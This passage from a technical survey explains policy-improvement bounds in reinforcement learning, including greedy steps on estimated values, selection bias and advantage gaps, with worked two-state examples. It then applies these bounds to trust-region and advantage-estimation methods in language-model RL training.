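The idea still works in the original example if we use the mixture's own constant. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the mixture is in Low 98% of the time and in High 2%, independently of its previous state. The average number of steps to the target is $0.98 \times (1/0.98) + 0.02 \times (1/0.02) = 2$. With average-reward advantages of 1 and 1.5, the one-step gains are at most 0.03, so the penalty is $2 \times 1 \times 0.03 \times 0.02 = 0.0012$. The predicted gain is 0.02, so the guaranteed gain is 0.0188, compared with a true gain of 0.0202.

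This guarantee is so close because each state of the mixture is independent of the one before. It also uses a property of the new policy that cannot be learned from the old data alone. Zhang and Ross concede that computing their penalty is impractical for large problems. Like Schulman and colleagues, they limit the divergence instead, and they report that the resulting average-reward version of TRPO clearly outperformed the original on the hardest of their simulated robot tasks.

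### Tests in deep reinforcement learning

TRPO maximises the policy advantage estimated from old data, which is called a surrogate because it stands in for the true return. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a simpler surrogate. It clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so that moving the ratio beyond a set range does not increase the objective further, and it has no explicit limit on the divergence. Lascu and colleagues point out that this clipped objective is not in general a lower bound on the gain, so maximising it does not guarantee an improvement.

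*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), by Ilyas and colleagues, tested how well these surrogates matched the true return of neural-network policies. Early in training, the surrogate and the return agreed. Later in training, they often diverged at the sample sizes typical at the time, so a step that raised the surrogate could lower the return. With many more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the return better, but PPO's did not.

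The improvement with sample size suggests that part of TRPO's mismatch came from noisy estimates rather than the shift in state visits. More data from the old policy can reduce noise, but it does not reduce the error from the new policy visiting different states. The continued mismatch for PPO is less surprising, because clipping changes the objective. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the learned value estimates fitted the true values poorly, so the advantages in these surrogates were inexact.

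Later studies mapped the return around a policy by changing the network's parameters in different directions. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) plotted both the return and PPO's surrogate, using 200,000 samples to approximate each well. It found that such plots do not always explain how well an agent learns. *Cliff Diving* (2022) maps the return for a wide range of environments, observing that earlier work, including that of Ilyas and colleagues, had done so only in limited contexts. It also notes that an agent's reward often drops sharply during training. A policy advantage measured just before such a drop gives only the local slope, so it can be positive even when a slightly larger step would lower the return.

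## Acting greedily on estimated values

The bounds on policy changes assumed that the agent knows its advantages exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them. A greedy policy based on estimates takes the action with the highest estimated value, which may be worse than the action it replaces. The performance difference lemma bounds how much performance one such step can lose.

### The loss from one greedy step

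Suppose the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, but its estimate $\hat V$ of the values of $\pi$ is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ in each state. It scores each action by

$$\hat Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s').$$

The reward part of the score is exact and the rest is discounted by one step, so each score is within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of the true action value. Let $\pi'$ take the action with the highest score. If $\pi$ is deterministic, then

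$$Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge \hat Q(s,\pi'(s)) - \gamma\varepsilon \ge \hat Q(s,\pi(s)) - \gamma\varepsilon \ge Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - 2\gamma\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality allows for the new action looking better than it is, and the last allows for the old action looking worse than it is. The middle one holds because the new action has the highest score. The factor of 2 therefore comes from comparing two estimates that may be wrong in opposite directions. (If $\pi$ is random, the same argument works with the average over its actions.)

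The one-step gain is thus at least $-2\gamma\varepsilon$ in every state. The agent may repeat the mistake at every step, so the lemma multiplies this loss by the horizon factor:

$$V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Kakade and Langford take this bound from a textbook and object that it only limits the damage, without guaranteeing any improvement.

If an agent estimates action values directly and each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, without the extra discount. *Homework 1* (2026), from a University of Washington reinforcement learning course, asks students to derive this form from the lemma for estimates of the optimal action values, where it bounds how far the greedy policy is from optimal.

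In a problem with $H$ steps and no discounting, the loss from acting greedily is at most twice the sum of the largest errors at each step. The same homework applies this bound to an agent that knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and samples every transition $N$ times. Errors in the estimated transitions accumulate backwards from the last step, so the action-value errors are at most of order $H^2/\sqrt N$. Summing these errors over the $H$ steps gives a loss of at most order $H^3/\sqrt N$. Ignoring logarithmic terms, if the horizon doubles, the agent needs 64 times as many samples to keep the same bound.

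### An example that reaches the bound

The two-state example shows that no smaller bound can hold in general. Let $\pi$ be the optimal policy at $\gamma = 0.9$, which invests when in Low (worth 22.5) and stays when in High (worth 25). Staying in Low once and then following $\pi$ is worth 21.25.

Suppose the agent underrates investing by 0.625 and overrates staying by the same amount. Both actions then appear to be worth 21.875. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it remains in Low forever and collects 1 at each step, for a return of 10. It loses 12.5, which is exactly $2 \times 0.625 \times 10$.

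Errors of 0.694 in the state values have the same effect. If the agent values Low at 23.194 and High at 24.306, both actions in Low again appear to be worth 21.875. The bound for state values is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.694 \times 10 = 12.5$.

The errors are less than 4% of the true values, but they reduce the agent's return by more than half. Staying in Low once and then investing would lose only 1.25. The greedy policy loses ten times as much because staying leaves the agent in Low, where it makes the same mistake again.

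An equally large error does less harm if the agent leaves the state afterwards. In High, staying is worth 25 and harvesting is worth 23.25, so errors of 0.875 can make the agent harvest. If it still invests in Low, it returns to High only every second step. Starting from High, it makes 5.26 discounted visits to High and loses 1.75 at each, for a total loss of 9.21. The bound on this loss is 17.5.

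An agent that keeps its current action in a tie would avoid switching to a worse action at exactly 0.625, but not if the errors were slightly larger.

### When errors do no harm

The greedy policy depends only on which action has the highest estimated value. The action gap in a state is the difference between the true values of its two best actions. If every action-value error is smaller than half the gap, the best action still has the highest estimate, because the errors cannot close the gap even if they have opposite signs. For state-value errors, the limit is the gap divided by $2\gamma$.

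In the example, the gaps are 1.25 in Low and 1.75 in High. The loss therefore does not grow smoothly with the error, as the bound does, but jumps:

| Largest action-value error | Largest loss from Low | Largest loss from High | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.625 | 0 | 0 | below 12.5 |
| from 0.625 to just below 0.875 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 to 17.5 |
| 0.875 or more | 12.5 | 13 | 17.5 or more |

In the last row, the agent may make both mistakes. If it does, and it starts from High, it harvests once and then stays in Low, which loses $1.75 + 9 \times 1.25 = 13$.

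Action gaps also help explain why rough value estimates often produce good policies. In a state with a large gap, the agent chooses wrongly only if the error is large, and in a state with a small gap, a wrong choice loses little value each time. The bound is reached only if the gap is exactly twice the error and the agent keeps returning to the state.

Van Roy gives an example with a queue of up to twenty customers and a server that can work at a slow or a fast speed. The optimal policy switches to the fast speed when the queue reaches 13. Policy iteration that approximates the values with a quadratic curve settles on a policy that switches at 9. It chooses the wrong speed at four queue lengths, but Van Roy reports that it performs almost as well as the optimal policy. By the lemma, its action gaps at those lengths must be small, or it must rarely reach them.

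Overrating every action in a state by the same amount, however large, does no harm because it doesn't change the order of the actions. The same is true of overrating every state by the same amount. The University of Washington homework includes the related result that adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises all optimal values by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and doesn't change the optimal policies. With estimated action values, only differences between the errors of actions in the same state can change the greedy choice, and these differences are at most $2\varepsilon$.

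Errors also do less harm when the current policy leaves more room for improvement. If the best action in a state has an advantage of $G$, the action the agent picks has an advantage of at least $G - 2\varepsilon$. In the two-state example, the original policy stays in Low and harvests in High, and the best advantages are 0.8 and 1.3, so the greedy step finds both improvements if all action-value errors are below 0.4. As the policy improves, the remaining advantages shrink, and the same errors can outweigh them.

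If an agent knows that its value estimates are off by at most $\varepsilon$, it can switch only when the new action appears more than $2\varepsilon$ better than the current one. Every switch is then a true improvement, and the policy improvement theorem applies. But the agent may miss real improvements. Errors can make an advantage look $2\varepsilon$ smaller than it is, and it must still appear larger than $2\varepsilon$, so the agent is sure to accept an advantage of 0.8 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2.

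### Average errors and the mismatch factor

A limit on the error in every state is hard to achieve in a large problem, but conservative policy iteration needs estimates that are accurate only on average. Kakade and Langford fit a function $f(s,a)$ to the advantages, take the largest error over actions in each state, and average it over the states that $\pi$ visits:

$$\bar e = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\max_a\big|A^\pi(s,a) - f(s,a)\big|.$$

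A policy that is greedy for $f$ loses at most twice the error in each state, by the same comparison as before. Its policy advantage is therefore within $2\bar e$ of the largest possible. Large errors in rarely visited states have little effect on this bound.

As with exact advantages, an average over the old policy's visits justifies only a small step towards the greedy policy. Starting from Low, the optimal policy in the two-state example spends 10% of its discounted time in Low and 90% in High. If the action-value errors are 0.625 in Low and zero in High, the average error is 0.0625. Always staying in Low has a policy advantage of $0.1 \times (-1.25) = -0.125$, which gives an estimated long-run loss of 1.25. The actual loss is 12.5, because the new policy spends all its time in Low.

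If the agent instead makes the wrong choice in Low only 10% of the time, it makes 1.1 discounted visits there and loses 0.14 in total.

A comparison with an optimal policy also involves the ratio of visits in the earlier bound on the shortfall, called the mismatch factor:

$$M = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}.$$

As before, $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states in training. If the average error stays below $\bar e$ in every round, conservative policy iteration ends, with high probability, at a policy whose shortfall is at most

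$$\frac{4\bar e}{1-\gamma}\,M.$$

One factor of 2 comes from the greedy choice, and the other from the stopping rule, which allows the best remaining policy advantage to be as large as $4\bar e$.

In the two-state example, suppose training runs begin equally often in Low and High, but performance is measured from Low. The original policy leaves High after one step, so it spends 5% of its discounted time there during training. The optimal policy, starting from Low, spends 90% of its discounted time in High, so $M = 18$. Starting every training run in High would double the original policy's share to 10% and halve $M$ to 9. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing starting states in this way, using prior knowledge of which states a good policy tends to visit.

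The factor can depend on the number of states, although the limit on the number of rounds does not. If training runs start evenly across a million states and the optimal policy spends 90% of its time in one of them, the share of time it spends there is 900,000 times the share of runs that start there. In the worst case, $M$ is the horizon factor times this ratio, because the current policy may leave its starting states immediately. Kakade and Langford acknowledge the related consequence that optimal policies are easier to learn when they visit a large part of the state space.

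### Selection bias

So far the errors could be positive or negative. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the highest one is biased upward, because an action is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive.

Suppose that in every state the agent has ten equally good actions, so all the true advantages are zero. The agent's estimate of each advantage has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average, so a greedy policy appears to gain 1.54 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the predicted long-run gain under the lemma is 15.4, but the actual gain is 0.

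The bias grows with the number of actions. The best-looking of two equally good actions appears 0.56 better than it is, and the best-looking of a hundred appears 2.51 better. Adding actions therefore makes a greedy step look more attractive, even when none of them is better than the existing ones.

Selection can also make the policy worse. Suppose the current action has an advantage of 0 and the nine alternatives each have an advantage of $-1$, with the same noise in the estimates. One of the alternatives has the highest estimate about 66% of the time. The greedy choice has an average estimated advantage of 0.75 and an average true advantage of $-0.66$. If every state is like this and the actions do not affect the next state, the predicted gain is 7.5, but the actual result is a loss of 6.6.

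An algorithm that uses the highest estimate as its new state value passes any overestimation on to earlier states. Oren and colleagues' *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* cites earlier findings that very greedy updates can make learning unstable by causing this overestimation, and that softer updates help.

### Checking the estimates and limiting the change

The simplest remedy is to choose actions with one set of data and evaluate them with another. The errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so they don't systematically inflate the estimated values of the chosen actions. In the example with ten equally good actions, the second estimate of the chosen action's value is zero on average.

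This check requires far less data than estimating each advantage accurately. With nine inferior alternatives, a new estimate in a single state has a standard deviation of 1, which is too large to judge that state. But averaging new estimates over 100 states reduces the standard error to about 0.11, small enough to distinguish a policy advantage of $-0.66$ from the 0.75 that the agent expected.

Conservative policy iteration includes such a check before every update. Kakade and Langford show that the number of trials required grows with the square of the number of actions and the inverse square of the permitted error, but does not depend on the number of states.

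Another remedy is to subtract a safety margin from each estimate. A lower confidence bound is a number that the true value exceeds with high probability, such as the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors for 95% confidence. An agent could switch only to actions whose advantage has a lower confidence bound above zero.

The margin must grow with the number of comparisons. With ten equally good actions and a margin of 1.64 standard errors, the agent still finds at least one apparent improvement 40% of the time. Reducing this to 5% requires a margin of 2.57, and keeping it at 5% across a thousand such states requires 4.4. If all the bounds hold at once, the improvement theorem applies to the whole change. However, a larger margin also makes the agent miss many smaller improvements.

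Lower bounds do not help an agent rank actions whose value estimates all have the same standard error, because subtracting the same margin from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. The margins affect the choice only if some estimates are more reliable than others, or if the agent compares the bounds with the value of its current policy.

Another option is to stay close to $\pi$, so that a wrong choice changes behaviour only slightly. In the example with nine inferior alternatives, following the greedy policy on one step in ten reduces the loss from 6.6 to 0.66, but staying close to $\pi$ reduces real gains as well. The guarantees for mixtures also require small changes to the policy, though here the changes are kept small to limit the effect of estimation errors as well as the shift in visits.

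Oren and colleagues separate the policy that acts from the policy whose values the agent learns. They change the acting policy slowly but update the other more greedily. With this modification, two standard algorithms performed as well as or better than before in every simulated control environment tested. Greedier updates are therefore not always harmful, even with learned values.

### Adjusting each estimate for its uncertainty

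*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren et al., October 2026) proposes a policy update that changes an action's probability less when its estimated advantage is less reliable. The paper assumes that the errors in the estimated action values are independent and normal with mean zero, and that the agent knows each error's variance $\sigma_Q^2(s,a)$.

The advantage compares an action with the average under $\pi$, so its error depends on the errors of all the actions in that state. Its variance is

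$$\sigma_A^2(s,a) = \big(1-\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2\sigma_Q^2(s,a) + \sum_{b \ne a}\pi(b \mid s)^2\,\sigma_Q^2(s,b).$$

Before seeing the data, the agent expects true advantages to be normally distributed around zero with variance $\tau^2$. Combining this expectation with the estimate $\hat A^\pi(s,a)$ by Bayes' rule gives a best guess that is closer to zero:

$$\tilde A(s,a) = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_A^2(s,a)}\,\hat A^\pi(s,a).$$

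The new policy maximises the average of these reduced advantages minus $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$. The solution is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde A(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

If all the variances are zero, this becomes the ordinary greedy policy as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the variances are all equal, the update reduces to the common exponential update that Gumbel MuZero uses.

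The update differs from one that uses lower confidence bounds because it moves uncertain estimates towards zero from both sides. With $\tau = \beta = 1$, three actions in the same state might have the following numbers:

| Estimated advantage | Standard error | Reduced advantage | Factor applied to the probability | Estimate minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.8 | 2.23 | +0.5 |
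| +1.5 | 2 | +0.3 | 1.35 | −0.5 |
| −1.5 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.74 | −3.5 |

(The agent applies the factors before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.) A greedy policy would choose the second action, but the update favours the first because its estimate is more reliable. The update also keeps much of the third action's probability, since the evidence against that action is weak. A lower bound would penalise the third action heavily because of its uncertainty.

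If the assumed spread of true advantages is right and the errors are independent, Bayes' rule also corrects for selection, so the reduced advantage of the best-looking action is correct on average. If the spread is wrong, some bias remains. With ten equally good actions, unit noise, equal starting probabilities and $\tau = 1$, the update reduces the apparent gain from 1.54 to 0.81, although the true gain is zero. To keep the calculation simple, the method also treats the advantages in a state as independent, although they share errors and must average to zero under $\pi$.

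The formula must use advantages, not action values. Oren and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1 and 2, where the worse action starts with probability 0.3 and has ten times the weight of the better one in the exponent. The correct update gives nearly all the probability to the better action, but using action values in the same formula gives 99.9% to the worse one.

Oren and colleagues prove that their update never lowers the average estimated action value in a state. This does not guarantee that the true values improve. For problems with a finite horizon, they also prove that repeated updates converge to the optimal values if each round has new, independent errors whose variances are known to the agent and shrink to zero.

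### Tests in mazes, board games and control tasks

Oren and colleagues first tested the update under conditions that match its assumptions. They computed exact action values in 20 randomly generated mazes, added normal noise, and gave the agent the variance of each error. After 40 rounds, the new update outperformed the greedy update, the common exponential update and a version of conservative policy iteration. Its lead grew with the noise. Replacing the estimates with lower confidence bounds did not help the greedy or exponential updates in this test.

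They then used it in GumbelAlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and searching ahead before each move. They assumed that the error variance of an action's estimated value is inversely proportional to the number of times the search tries that action, which varies between actions. The original program uses only the count of the most-tried action to set one step size for the whole state.

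On a 9×9 Go board, the modified program finished training 107.8 Elo points above the original, averaged over five training runs for each version. That is an expected score of about 65% by the usual Elo formula. Adding a network output that predicts a separate value for each action raised the difference to 277 points, or about 83%. The same addition made the original program weaker, which fits the authors' expectation that per-action predictions are useful only if the agent allows for their uncertainty.

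The chess experiment compared only ways of choosing moves, using the same trained network for every version. The version using the new update with the additional output played best at every amount of search tested, as it did in a matching test on Go. These results show that the update improves play with a given network, but not that it trains a better chess player.

The continuous-control tests covered two existing algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic learned ten simulated movement tasks by trial and error, and ReBRAC learned four from fixed sets of recorded data. Both tests used the disagreement between two value networks to estimate uncertainty, and a gradient-based approximation of the update. The average score improved in both cases.

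The maze results are the clearest evidence that allowing for known uncertainty helps, because the other experiments violate some of the assumptions. In a search, for example, an action may receive many trials partly because its early estimates were too high. Oren and colleagues describe this as a "winner's curse" that does not shrink at the usual rate with more trials. They therefore give frequently tried actions less weight when training the additional output than unbiased estimates would justify. The gains in Go suggest that the update can work despite such errors, but Elo measures only final playing strength, not whether each update improved the policy.

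### The advantage gap as a certificate

An agent also needs a test for whether its policy is good enough. *Strongly-Polynomial Time and Validation Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Ju and Lan, 2024) points out that researchers usually judge a trained policy by comparing it with other algorithms or with human performance. Neither comparison shows how far the policy is from optimal.

They propose the advantage gap, which is the largest advantage of any action in a state:

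$$G^\pi(s) = \max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

An action gap compares the two best actions with each other, whereas the advantage gap compares the best action with the current policy. It limits the policy's shortfall from both sides:

$$G^\pi(s) \le V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s'}G^\pi(s').$$

The upper bound comes from the performance difference lemma, as shown earlier. The lower bound follows from the policy improvement theorem, because switching to a greedy policy raises the value of $s$ by at least $G^\pi(s)$. The policy is therefore close to optimal in every state if and only if all the advantage gaps are small, although how small they must be depends on the horizon factor.

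For the original policy in the two-state example, the lower limits are 0.8 in Low and 1.3 in High, far below the actual shortfalls of 12.5 and 13.

With estimated action values, the certificate must allow for estimation error. If $\pi$ is deterministic and each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true action value, the true gap is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the estimated one. Suppose the agent follows the optimal policy in the two-state example and its estimates are off by at most 0.05. No other action has a higher estimated value in either state, so the estimated gap is zero in both. The certificate then guarantees that the policy's return is within $2 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 1$ of the optimal return.

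Selection bias is safer here than in a greedy update because it makes a good policy look worse than it is. If the estimated advantages are correct on average, taking their maximum overstates the gap on average. With ten equally good actions and unit noise, the estimated gap is 1.54, so the agent would conclude that it might be 15.4 short of optimal when it is already optimal. A single estimate can still be too low, so the agent needs a confidence margin before it relies on the result.

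Ju and Lan reduce the effect of noise by combining estimates from a series of policies. They add up each action's advantages over the series before taking the maximum, which gives a bound on the total shortfall of those policies. If the noise in each of 100 rounds is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the overstatement falls from 1.54 to 0.15. The bound limits the average shortfall over the series, so the last policy may be better or worse than that average.

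The certificate also depends on the largest gap over all states. When there are too many states to check, an unexamined one could have a large advantage. Averaging the gap over visited states takes less computation, but converting that average into a bound on the shortfall reintroduces the mismatch factor, which depends on the unknown optimal policy.

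## Advantages and update limits in language-model training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve its responses. The model writes many responses, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. The performance difference lemma gives the exact gain from such an update. But when the gain is predicted from responses written before the update, the worst-case error grows with the square of the response length, which can reach thousands of tokens.

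### Text generation as a decision problem

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the transition appends it. The policy is the model. The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting. With this 0/1 reward, the value of a state is the probability of finishing with a correct answer, and the advantage of a token is the change it makes to that probability.

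Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem. It chooses a good approach, which raises the chance to 0.7, then makes a mistake that lowers it to 0.4, then fixes the mistake and answers correctly. The advantages of these three steps are $+0.2$, $-0.3$ and $+0.6$. They add up to 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5.

For responses of at most $T$ tokens, the lemma is

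$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the performance difference lemma with the usual telescoping sum, after padding short responses with end-of-text tokens that earn no reward. Appending a token is deterministic, so the advantages add up to the reward minus the starting value in every response, not only on average.

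Two of the lemma's conditions hold almost automatically. The state contains the whole text, so nothing the model wrote earlier is hidden. Responses have a maximum length, so no value is left over at the end. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) assumes such a limit and leaves the finished state out of the visit counts, since its undiscounted count would be infinite. The remaining counts add up to the expected response length, which replaces the horizon factor.

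The improvement theorem is harder to use. All contexts share the same parameters, so training cannot improve the model's choice in each one separately. There are also too many possible texts to check the one-step gain in every one. The advantages are only estimates, because an accurate value for a single prefix (the text up to some point) would take many sampled continuations, and each response contains as many prefixes as tokens.

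### How the error grows with length

Training algorithms estimate the gain by averaging the new policy's one-step gains over text the old policy wrote. The general bounds on the error in this estimate contain the horizon factor, which is infinite without discounting, but the same argument gives a finite bound for text of fixed length. Suppose that the next-token distribution changes by at most $\delta$ in total variation in every context, and that no advantage exceeds 1 in absolute value.

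As in the bound of Schulman and colleagues, the one-step gain in any context then lies between $-2\delta$ and $2\delta$. Before token $t$, the two policies have had $t-1$ chances to write different tokens, so their distributions over contexts differ by at most $(t-1)\delta$. The error at token $t$ is at most twice the largest gain times this distance, or $4\delta^2(t-1)$. Adding these up gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 4\delta^2(t-1) = 2\delta^2\,T(T-1).$$

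With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is about 2, twice the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.0001$ it is about 0.02. (For a reward in that range, all the action values in a context lie within 1 of each other, which halves the bound. At $\delta = 0.001$ it still covers the whole range.)

The bound can be far above the actual error. Suppose a 1,000-token answer is correct only if every token is right, and the model picks each right token with probability 0.999. It succeeds 36.8% of the time. Raising each probability to 0.9995 raises the success rate to 60.6%, a gain of 0.239. The gain estimated from the old data is only 0.184, because they contain too few long prefixes without a mistake. The estimate is off by 0.055, but the bound allows an error of 0.50, so it cannot rule out a loss. The bound guarantees an improvement only if each probability rises by less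 than 0.00018, and the largest gain it can guarantee is 0.017.

Reweighting the old data, as described earlier, removes the error in principle. Li, Wu and colleagues weight each token's advantage by the probability ratio of the text up to and including that token. The ratio leaves out later tokens because the advantage already averages over what the old policy would write next. But the weights can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the new policy than under the old one, the last token's weight is about 21,000.

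Their training method, EPIC, therefore takes the $t$-th root of the weight at token $t$, which keeps it near 1. Taking the root also makes the training objective differ from the exact gain, so their proof of improvement does not cover it. In tests with old data and a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its component networks for each token, EPIC scored 6.5 percentage points higher than GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response.

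### Tighter bounds for long responses

The $T^2$ comes from letting the contexts drift apart by up to $\delta$ with every token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a slower drift from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If each token's divergence is at most $\kappa$, the divergence between the distributions over the first $t-1$ tokens is at most $(t-1)\kappa$. Total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence, so the contexts differ by at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\kappa/2}$. Small changes of this kind are hard to detect even in a long text, just as it takes many tosses to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one. The resulting bound on the error is about

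$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{3/2}\kappa.$$

With $\kappa = 2\times10^{-6}$, total variation is at most 0.001 per token, and the bound for 1,000 tokens is 0.084 instead of 2.

The improvement depends on where the probability moves. In the 1,000-token example, the update lowers the probability of a mistake from 0.001 to 0.0005. The total variation is tiny, but the proportional change to this rare token is large, and the divergence is $1.9\times10^{-4}$. The new bound is about 8. A variant that uses both distances gives 0.41, slightly better than the original 0.50 but still above the predicted gain.

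Li, Liu and colleagues also give a bound that grows in proportion to $T$. It is $4T\delta$ multiplied by the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole responses. For 4,096 tokens, with $\delta = 0.005$ and a whole-response distance of 0.05, this bound is 4.1, while the classical bound at the corresponding divergence is 1,677. A bound of 4.1 is still four times the largest reward, although they describe their guarantees as the first useful ones for long responses. In this case, the whole-response distance alone limits the true change in return to 0.05.

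*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives another bound, which replaces the worst-case distance with an average. For rewards up to 1, its penalty is four times the expected sum of the total variation distances over a response's tokens. The predicted gain is at most twice that sum, so the bound can limit a loss but cannot guarantee an improvement.

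### Deciding which updates to block

Qi and colleagues show that the probability ratio, which PPO clips, is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, but moves only about 0.01 of probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, yet PPO allows it because the ratio is 0.81. Their method, DPPO, uses the amount of probability moved instead. In five large experiments on maths problems, it was more stable than the clipped baselines and reached better scores.

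Trust Region Masking discards a whole response if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. Its guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context that can occur, in which case the method discards nothing. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore does not apply when the method discards any responses. Long responses are more likely to contain a token whose divergence exceeds the threshold, so the method favours short ones.

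In the experiments, masking with a threshold of 0.05 kept training stable, while token clipping did not. That threshold is 500 times the divergence in the numerical illustration, so the theory cannot explain the stability. The result supports masking as a way to remove bad data.

Developers apply these limits to different units. Li, Wu and colleagues report that clipping is applied to each token in training DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, but to whole responses in training Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld. The lemma allows either choice. If a whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the only state, so the distribution of contexts cannot shift, but the probability ratio is the product of the ratios for all the response's tokens. For agents that exchange several messages with their environment, each message can be one action. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)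 proves that the message-level and token-level predictions then differ only because of the shift in the distribution of unfinished text within a message.

### When the sampling and training models differ

The old policy in the lemma is the one that generated the text. In practice, one program generates responses quickly and another computes the updates. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same parameters, because they add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can activate a different component network, which Li, Liu and colleagues say can move a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. Some responses also come from an earlier version of the model.

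All these differences count towards $\delta$. If the two programs differ by 0.001 per token, the $T^2$ bound for 1,000 tokens is 2 before any update.

Qi and colleagues tested the consequences on 1,460 maths problems that the initial model could already solve, so a stable method should end near 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit on the update collapsed, even at very low learning rates. A method also collapsed if it measured the change from the training program's probabilities rather than from those of the program that sampled the text. DPPO collapsed too when they changed only this. This agrees with the lemma, in which the old policy must be the one that generated the data.

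They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. It was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more after a poor response. These made up at most 0.5% of updates.

The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this corrects the choice of the next token but not the distribution of the text before it. This partial correction can also be very noisy. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, their bound on the update's error was more than twenty times as large with the exact ratios as with no correction.

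Capping large ratios reduces noise but adds bias. Qi and colleagues found that a fixed cap made training collapse sooner, and suspect that it suppresses rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. Yu and colleagues loosen the cap for less probable tokens, and report the best average score on all three models they tested. These findings are compatible, since both groups object to treating rare and common tokens alike.

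Another approach reduces the difference itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including number formats with smaller rounding errors and replaying the recorded choices of component networks during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that generates and trains with the same program and a single copy of the parameters. A small numerical gap remains, and a response that the model begins under one policy may still finish several updates later.

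### Advantages from a learned value model

PPO usually uses a second network to estimate the value of each prefix. The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the estimated value after the token minus the estimated value before it. For the last token, the actual reward replaces the estimated value after it. Each token has its own advantage, so the slip in the earlier example could have an estimate of $-0.3$ even though the final answer was correct.

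Errors in these values weaken the guarantee. Only errors in the values of the next prefixes matter, because an error in the current prefix's value shifts the advantage of every possible next token equally. If every value is within $\eta$ of the truth, these errors can change the predicted gain by up to $2\delta\eta$ per token. For $T = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the total can reach 0.02, as large as the error from shifted contexts. Smaller updates do not solve this problem, because the predicted gain and the error in it both shrink in proportion to $\delta$.

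Using the final reward instead of the next value removes this bias, since the average final reward after a token is that token's true action value. But a single reward of 0 or 1 is a noisy estimate of a probability. Qi and colleagues add that value networks for language models take a lot of compute to train and are often inaccurate, which is why many developers no longer use them.

### Advantages from a group of responses

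Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage estimate. If half the responses are correct, each token of a correct response gets $+1$, even if that token is a mistake.

This is still right on average if we ignore the division by the standard deviation. In the earlier example, the chance of success was 0.7 before the slip and 0.4 after it. Relative to a group average of 0.5, responses that make the slip average $-0.1$, while all responses that reach the same point average $+0.2$. The difference is $-0.3$, the true advantage. The shared $+0.2$ has no average effect on the update, just as subtracting the state value has none on the policy gradient. But the same long prefix almost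 never occurs twice, so the data contain one noisy reward for each context.

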